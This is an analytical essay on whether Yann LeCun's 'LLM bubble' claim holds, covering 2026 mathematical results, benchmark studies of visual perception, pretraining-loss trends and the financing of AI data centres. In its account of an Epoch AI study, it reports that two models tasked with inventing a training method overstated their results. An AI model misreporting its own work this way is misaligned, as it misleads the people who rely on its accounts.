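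Two mathematical results from 2026 refute the claim, at least for the systems that LLM developers now build, because the answers were not yet known and no model could have retrieved them. In May, an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (May 2026). A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, made with AI, followed in November. The hypothesis concerns the distribution of prime numbers and had been open since 1859.

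In Seoul in October 2026, LeCun granted that LLMs are good at mathematics and coding. This is a retreat from what he said in March 2025, but it does not affect his argument about the physical world. Mathematics and code are written in symbols, and a computer can check many of the answers. This suits *reinforcement learning*, in which a model tries many answers and training strengthens whatever led to the successful ones.

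LLMs have done less well at research that depends on slow and noisy experiments. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. Both overstated their results. The study is the best recent evidence for LeCun's view of invention, but newer models have since replaced the two it tested. Two of the newer models did better, but they already knew of the human method, so their results are weak evidence about invention.

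### Are the returns diminishing?

LeCun said he expected diminishing returns because developers had nearly run out of natural text. He added that artificial data and hired experts could fill some gaps, but at rapidly rising cost.

In November 2026 OpenAI published figures on how well its models predict text before any reinforcement learning. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, posted a proposal to use this as a shared measure of progress, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. *Perplexity* is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, and its logarithm is the *pretraining loss*. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the figures for METR, a group that evaluates AI models, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The figures cover 13 models, measured on OpenAI's own code. The loss fell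 by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times faster. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity used to fall by 2 per cent a year and now falls by 14 per cent.

A forum user, gw (2026), offers a possible ordinary explanation in *gw's Shortform*, arguing that OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up pretraining, then fixed the problem and applied two years of research at once. If so, the slow progress LeCun saw in 2025 was partly due to one company's engineering trouble rather than a limit of the method.

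The faster fall in loss has not produced an equally sharp jump in ability. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR noted on 5 December that two general measures of capability show no similar break in trend. METR suggested, as an explanation, that models may differ in how well they use additional output tokens. Still, both measures were already rising quickly. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four metrics by April.

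LeCun could still be right about cost. METR measured progress per year, not per dollar, and OpenAI planned to roughly triple its spending on computation in 2026. Each gain may be getting more expensive even as gains arrive faster. But his statement has done badly as a forecast that progress would slow down.

### What do the models still get wrong?

If LeCun is right about the physical world, LLMs should do worse with images than with text, and they do. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models got 96 to 98 per cent right on a single try. When they had to be right every time, across repeated tries and close variants, their average fell to 85.8 per cent. Visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of wrong answers, and extra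 reasoning helped much less with perception than with text. The researchers chose questions likely to make models fail, so the test is a better guide to where models fail than to how often they fail in ordinary use.

Tests of harder visual tasks have produced similar results. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) tested 24 models and attributed 53 per cent of their failures to perception and only 5 per cent to abstract reasoning. In *TuringSpace* (2026), models manipulate objects on a screen, and they fail most often because they misjudge depth. They often misread even the results of their own actions, which is close to what LeCun means by lacking a world model.

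Other results fit his theory badly. In *FlowBench* (2026), GPT-6 Astra, which had no special module for geometry, correctly answered 94.2 per cent of questions about the relative positions of objects, against 87.2 per cent for people. The comparison is rough, because people and models answered different subsets of the questions. On *TuringSpace*, GPT-6 Astra failed 97 of 375 attempts and Gemini 4 Argon failed 153, and perception errors made up most of the difference. Since these errors vary so much between models of the same general kind, they don't look like the result of a fixed limit.

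Robotics supports LeCun more clearly, because it has had no breakthrough comparable to those in mathematics. A robot that could do the chores in an unfamiliar house would be much stronger evidence against him than another mathematical proof. But the V-JEPA 2 trials show that his own approach had not solved the problem either.

### Are today's systems still LLMs?

At the London panel in November 2025, Bengio said people should stop calling today's systems LLMs. The distinction matters because LeCun's most careful claim is that *just* scaling up LLMs won't produce human-level AI, and developers now do more than scale them. They add reinforcement learning, tools such as search engines and program interpreters, and extra computation for reasoning before an answer.

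These additions can matter as much as scale. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with its later reasoning model, o3. Their pretraining losses were roughly equal, but GPT-4o scored 127 on a capability index and o3 scored 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, writes that reinforcement learning teaches Anthropic's models to solve science problems and write code, among other things.

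If reinforcement learning and tools count as new ideas, LeCun may well be right that scaling alone fails. But then his claim has little bearing on the systems companies are selling, since no leading lab relies on scaling alone. If these additions count as part of an LLM, his claim does apply to those systems, and the mathematical results are strong evidence against his account of what LLMs can't do.

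In March 2025 LeCun said that a future AI capable of real invention would not be an LLM but might use one as a component, much as the brain uses a small area to produce speech. An LLM that searches for proofs and has a program check them could fit that description, so his definition doesn't clearly separate an LLM from a larger system that uses one. His case would be stronger if the missing component turned out to be a world model like JEPA, and weaker if the same LLMs learned to handle the physical world through more images, video and practice.

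## Can the belief be a bubble if the investment is not?

LeCun's distinction works only if the data centres would still have paying customers after investors stopped believing that LLMs lead to human-level AI. The main objection is that the belief helps to pay for the data centres:

1. AI labs raise money partly on the promise of human-level AI.
2. They commit much of that money to computation.
3. Other companies build data centres, and borrow to build them, because the labs have ordered the capacity.
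4. So if investors lose the belief, some of the data centres lose their customers.

LeCun himself linked the belief to the investment at Brown in April 2026, when he said that an industry with hundreds of billions invested was counting on LLMs to reach human level.

### How does the belief pay for data centres?

Some labs raise money on this promise. In *The U.S. Is Betting the Economy on 'Scaling' AI*, the economist Servaas Storm quotes OpenAI's Sam Altman as saying, "I don't care if we burn $50 billion a year, we're building AGI". AGI (artificial general intelligence) is roughly what LeCun calls human-level AI. Anthropic's pitch is a little different. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the company's share-offering document, concludes that Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI build better AI, and that the company expects to lose to rivals if this fails.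 An AI system might build better AI without understanding the physical world. But anyone who agrees with LeCun that LLMs can't invent solutions to new problems has little reason to expect the plan to work.

Investors were still keen. In November 2026 Anthropic raised $81 billion by selling shares at $83 each, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic to debut on Wall Street with a $1.5 trillion valuation*). It was the largest IPO on record, and the shares closed their first day up 17 per cent at $97.17 (AP, 2026, *Anthropic Surges In Market Debut After Biggest IPO On Record*).

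The offer price valued Anthropic at about 22 times its annualised third-quarter revenue. If a mature company is worth 25 times its yearly profit, Anthropic would need a yearly profit of $60 billion to justify that valuation, which is nearly as much as its annualised revenue. So buyers expect it to grow several times larger. They could expect that without believing in human-level AI, because its third-quarter revenue alone was nearly four times its revenue for all of 2025. The valuation is good evidence that financing depends on expected growth, but much weaker evidence that it depends on the belief LeCun attacks.

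Anthropic's share price is also unstable. Terrats wrote in Fortune's *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?* (December 2026) that the shares fell below $83 within a week. By 4 December they were about 45 per cent above that price, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (December 2026). The company's market value swung by over $650 billion in about a fortnight, and its customers can't have changed nearly as much.

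Anthropic's spending commitments are much firmer than its income. Its customers can leave at any time, as Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. Ortutay reports $900 billion of commitments, including $70 billion due within twelve months, and Mowshowitz counts roughly $800 billion. Both totals are well above Tully's, perhaps because the three treat leases differently. But Anthropic had $131 billion on hand in October, by Mowshowitz's count, and the flotation added about $79 billion. At $70 billion a year, that would last three years, so its suppliers would not suffer immediately if investors changed their minds.

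Oracle is more exposed. In September 2025 it signed a $300 billion deal to supply OpenAI with computation. Fortune (2026) reports that Oracle has nearly $130 billion of debt and $260 billion of lease commitments for AI projects that have yet to begin. It also reports that Oracle spent $23.7 billion more cash than it took in during its last financial year. The deal is worth about thirteen years of OpenAI's revenue at the rate of early 2026, so OpenAI can pay only if its revenue grows enormously or investors keep making up the difference. Oracle is the best example for the objection because its lenders are betting that OpenAI will keep its promises, whether or not they have an opinion about human-level AI.

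### What would be left if investors stopped believing?

The best reply on LeCun's behalf is that ordinary users would keep paying for programming tools and assistants even if labs gave up on human-level AI. Anthropic's revenue makes this convincing. But those labs would also cut their research, which took up about half of OpenAI's computation in 2025. If a lab with that split stopped all its research, its inference would have to double to keep the same machines busy. Lower prices would bring in some of that extra use, but the owners of the machines would bear the cost.

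The chips could also run other kinds of AI. Bill Dally of Nvidia said in London that because Nvidia's chips are flexible, they would be even more valuable than specialised ones if a new design replaced today's models. Storm argues instead that the chips, cooling and networks form a closed system that is hard to repurpose. Dally is more convincing on this point, because a JEPA is also a neural network and the same chips can train it.

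The timing is a bigger problem. According to Brown University, LeCun said there that within five years researchers might "at the very best" be convinced that they were on a good path to human-level intelligence. By then most of the chips installed in 2026 will be near the end of their useful lives. His own approach may produce useful products sooner, but AMI Labs is still far too small a customer to replace OpenAI.

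A defender can add that the losses would fall on particular firms and lenders, and that someone else would take over the machines, much as Anthropic now rents xAI's. But in its *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, the Bank of England described AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and said that stress in one area was increasingly likely to spread to another.

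Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports that the Bank of England expects the largest cloud companies to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, about 8 per cent of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings. The Bank puts these companies' debts and off-balance-sheet commitments at more than $4 trillion. Many of the commitments are leases and guarantees to separate companies that own the data centres, so outsiders find it hard to judge who would have to pay in a crisis. The Bank warned that the financing could come under strain if investors lowered their expectations of AI revenue. Investors could do so without changing their minds about human-level AI, for instance if businesses found AI agents less useful than they had hoped.

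Companies on the Nasdaq exchange lost more than $4 trillion of market value in one week of November before partly recovering, and the Bank saw only limited effects on other markets. This mild test supports the view that shareholders can absorb a fall in prices, but it provides little evidence about what would happen if a company with Oracle's debts could not repay them.

Ben Thompson, who writes the business newsletter Stratechery, is more optimistic about a crash. In *The Benefits of Bubbles*, which does not respond to LeCun, he has no doubt that AI is a bubble, since OpenAI had agreed to $1.4 trillion of deals on $13 billion of revenue. But he follows the economist Carlota Perez, who argued that speculation pays for infrastructure that more prudent investors would not build. In the 1990s telecoms companies laid far too much optical fibre and went bankrupt, and later internet businesses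 used the fibre for almost nothing.

If Thompson is right, LeCun's two claims can both be true for a reason LeCun didn't give. Investors fund the infrastructure because of a false belief and lose their money, but the public keeps something useful. The spending is then "not wasted" for society even though it is a financial bubble.

Chips, however, age much faster than fibre. Thompson himself notes that most big cloud companies write chips off over five years, and he thinks even that may be generous. He puts more hope in chip factories and power supplies. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, says the company's sites and power last 15 to 20 years. *AI's double bubble trouble* (Thornhill, 2025) cites an estimate by the analysts Azeem Azhar and Nathan Warren that about a third of AI capital spending goes into short-lived assets such as chips, which are useful for frontier work for about three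 years. Much of what the rest buys might outlast a crash.

### Where do others put the bubble?

On the London panel, Huang, Dally, Bengio and Li all spoke about the boom before LeCun did, so none of them was answering him. His own remarks were partly a response, and he cited Dally and Huang when he said that assistants would need a great deal of computation.

Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said that most of the fibre laid during the dot-com boom was unused, whereas almost every AI chip was in use, according to the transcript in The Singju Post. He argued that the need for chips would keep growing because AI has to compute each answer afresh, and both the number of users and the computation per answer were rising. This is a real difference from 1999, but orders for chips also depend on what buyers expect to need years from now.

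Dally saw no bubble. He thought that AI had reached perhaps 1 per cent of eventual demand and that more efficient models would make new uses affordable.

Yoshua Bengio was more careful, saying that AI had improved steadily on many tests but that this might not continue, and that there would be "financial consequences" if it fell short of expectations. This is the dependence objection, and LeCun, who spoke later, did not address it. Fei-Fei Li said that markets sometimes correct themselves. She then said that the best language-based models failed even rudimentary tests of spatial intelligence, the ability to perceive and act in space, which is her field. Her view of the limits of LLMs is close to LeCun's, but she didn't say whether the valuations were justified.

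Andrew Ng, who runs an AI start-up studio, separates spending on applications, inference and training. In *Understanding the AI Bubble*, a letter that doesn't respond to LeCun, he argues that investors put too little into applications and that inference still needs much more capacity. He thinks a bubble is most likely in training infrastructure, because freely available models are gaining ground and matching an existing model gets cheaper every year. This is more useful to an investor than LeCun's version, which treats all infrastructure alike. But training and inference aren't fully separate. If labs stopped training, they would offer their chips for inference, and rents would fall for everyone who owns chips. Ng recognizes that such a glut would benefit people who build applications, but he worries that a collapse in training could put investors off AI as a whole.

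Clem Delangue, who heads the AI model-sharing platform Hugging Face, used the phrase closest to LeCun's. On 18 November 2025, twelve days after the London panel, he told an Axios event in New York that there was an "LLM bubble" (Axios, *The AI bubble is actually an LLM bubble, Hugging Face CEO says*, 2025). According to TechCrunch's *Hugging Face CEO says we're in an 'LLM bubble'*, he thought too much attention and money had gone into the idea that one huge model would solve every problem. He also thought AI for biology, chemistry, images and video was only beginning.

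Delangue was making his own claim, not replying to LeCun, and unlike LeCun he included the investment in his bubble. He said that it might burst in 2026. That looks wrong, because under four weeks of the year are left and an LLM company has just held the biggest flotation in history.

Some technology investors distinguish a good industrial bubble, which builds things, from a bad financial one, which only inflates prices. In a Financial Times column on 16 October 2025, three weeks before the panel, John Thornhill wrote that both were probably happening at once. He asked whether OpenAI, which was on course to burn $8.5 billion that year, could be worth $500 billion unless it reached AGI. Eric Schmidt, Google's former head, had told him that a company that did would probably be worth more than any other in history.

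Schmidt's remark helps explain how a belief can raise a share price even among investors who think it is probably false. Suppose a lab's ordinary business is worth $300 billion, and investors see a 5 per cent chance that the lab will instead become worth $20 trillion. They should value it at nearly $1.3 trillion. If they then decide that LeCun is right and the chance is zero, the price falls by about three quarters, even though the lab has lost no customers. The lab would also find it much harder to raise money for its next data centre.

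### Why do some critics reject the spending itself?

Ed Zitron, Servaas Storm, Gary Marcus and Jim Chanos all made their cases independently of LeCun. They doubt the investment that he defended.

Zitron, a technology writer, told the Carnegie Endowment that his main concern is how much depends on a few customers who may not be able to pay. He says that Oracle's survival depends on OpenAI keeping its promise to spend $300 billion. In Where's Your Ed At's *The AI Industry Is Losing*, he also quotes the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks. The bank found that AI spending by the five largest cloud companies was growing faster than their earnings and free cash flow, and that some were borrowing to make up the difference.

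Storm expects a crash for four reasons. Customers won't pay enough, because they can switch to cheap Chinese models. Companies are borrowing to buy chips that may be obsolete in two or three years. Shortages of workers, materials and grid connections will delay construction. And scaling is failing because LLMs lack proper world models, an argument LeCun also makes but Storm uses against the investment. The third reason weakens the first, since slow construction would keep computation scarce and support its price.

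Storm also describes circular deals, in which suppliers help to fund their customers. The chip maker AMD, for example, gave OpenAI the right to buy 10 per cent of AMD at a penny a share to win its business. Sales to such customers are weaker evidence of what final users will pay.

His argument about costs is less convincing. He says the cost of inference has risen about tenfold in two years, even though the price of a million tokens fell from $20 to $0.40. He also says a typical business query grew from about 220 tokens to 22,000. By those figures, the cost of a query only doubled, from 0.44 to 0.88 cents, so most of a tenfold rise would have to come from people using AI more. Since he wrote, Anthropic's customers have also paid heavily for agents despite cheaper alternatives.

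Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neural science at New York University, shares LeCun's doubts about LLMs but draws the opposite conclusion about the investment. *Hyperscalers could end up resembling airlines* (Ma, 2026) reports the case Marcus made in the Financial Times in June. He argued that the labs all build more or less the same product, so none can keep its prices up, while each must keep buying expensive hardware from outside suppliers. He compares them to airlines and expects customers to get most of the benefit. He also fears that governments might have to rescue AI companies if the losses reached banks and pension funds.

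This is a serious problem for LeCun's economic argument because it remains even if he is right about demand. The evidence so far is mixed. Rapidly falling costs make it hard for any lab to keep its prices up, but Anthropic still takes in far more than it spends on computation, which doesn't suggest a ruinous price war.

Chanos, an investor known for spotting the fraud at the energy company Enron early, looks at the *incremental return on capital*:

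incremental return = added yearly profit ÷ added investment

If a company invests another $100 billion and its yearly profit rises by $7 billion, the return is 7 per cent. If its investors could get 9 per cent elsewhere at similar risk, the project is a poor use of their money, even though profits are growing and every chip is in use. In a podcast with Marcus in September 2026, Chanos said that this return had peaked in 2024 at the big cloud companies and would fall below their cost of capital by mid-2027 if the decline continued. Long (龙) recounts the conversation in Chinese in *“AI空头”思考*. The mid-2027 date comes from extending a trend, so it is much less certain than the decline itself.

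Chanos also explained why a boom can end suddenly. When a start-up spends a dollar on Nvidia's chips, Nvidia records a dollar of revenue and 75 cents of profit at once, but the start-up spreads the cost over five to ten years. The industry's total profits therefore look high while the buying lasts. If funding runs out, Nvidia's revenue disappears and the start-up still has years of costs to record. He recalled that orders at Cisco, which made equipment for the early internet, were growing by 70 per cent in December 2000 and falling by 30 per cent in January 2001. He thinks a similar collapse is possible even while long-term demand keeps growing.

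The investor Val Zlatev has countered that rents for old chips are soaring, according to GMT8 Press. Chanos answers that owners mistake today's price for a permanent one. But he made an exception for Microsoft and Meta, which he said had the best incremental returns because they have customers of their own. This helps LeCun, whose defence of the investment in March 2025 was mainly about Meta.

### LeCun's interests

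In 2025 LeCun worked for Meta, which was building data centres and selling smart glasses, and he gave the glasses as a reason the data centres would be worth the money. His claim about a bubble in beliefs about LLMs didn't help his employer. Meta was turning towards more powerful LLMs under a new chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, according to Fortune (2025). On 18 November, twelve days after the London panel, LeCun confirmed that he was leaving. Meta planned a partnership with his new company but did not invest in it.

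LeCun's company, AMI Labs, gains if investors turn away from LLMs. The Next Web called him "the least disinterested person" to warn of a bubble, while adding that this did not make him wrong. While he worked at Meta, he was already saying that LLMs would not reach human level, so the company probably grew out of the belief. His view of AI investment deserves more suspicion, because it became gloomier after he left Meta and started competing for funding.

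A speaker's stake in a claim is a good reason to look for what he has left out, such as the profits and debts that LeCun didn't mention in London. But whether a data centre will earn back its cost depends on rents, interest and how long the chips last, not on LeCun's stake. The others in this argument have stakes too. Huang and Dally were selling chips, Ng builds companies that make applications, Delangue's platform benefits when customers use many models instead of one, and Chanos makes money when share prices fall.
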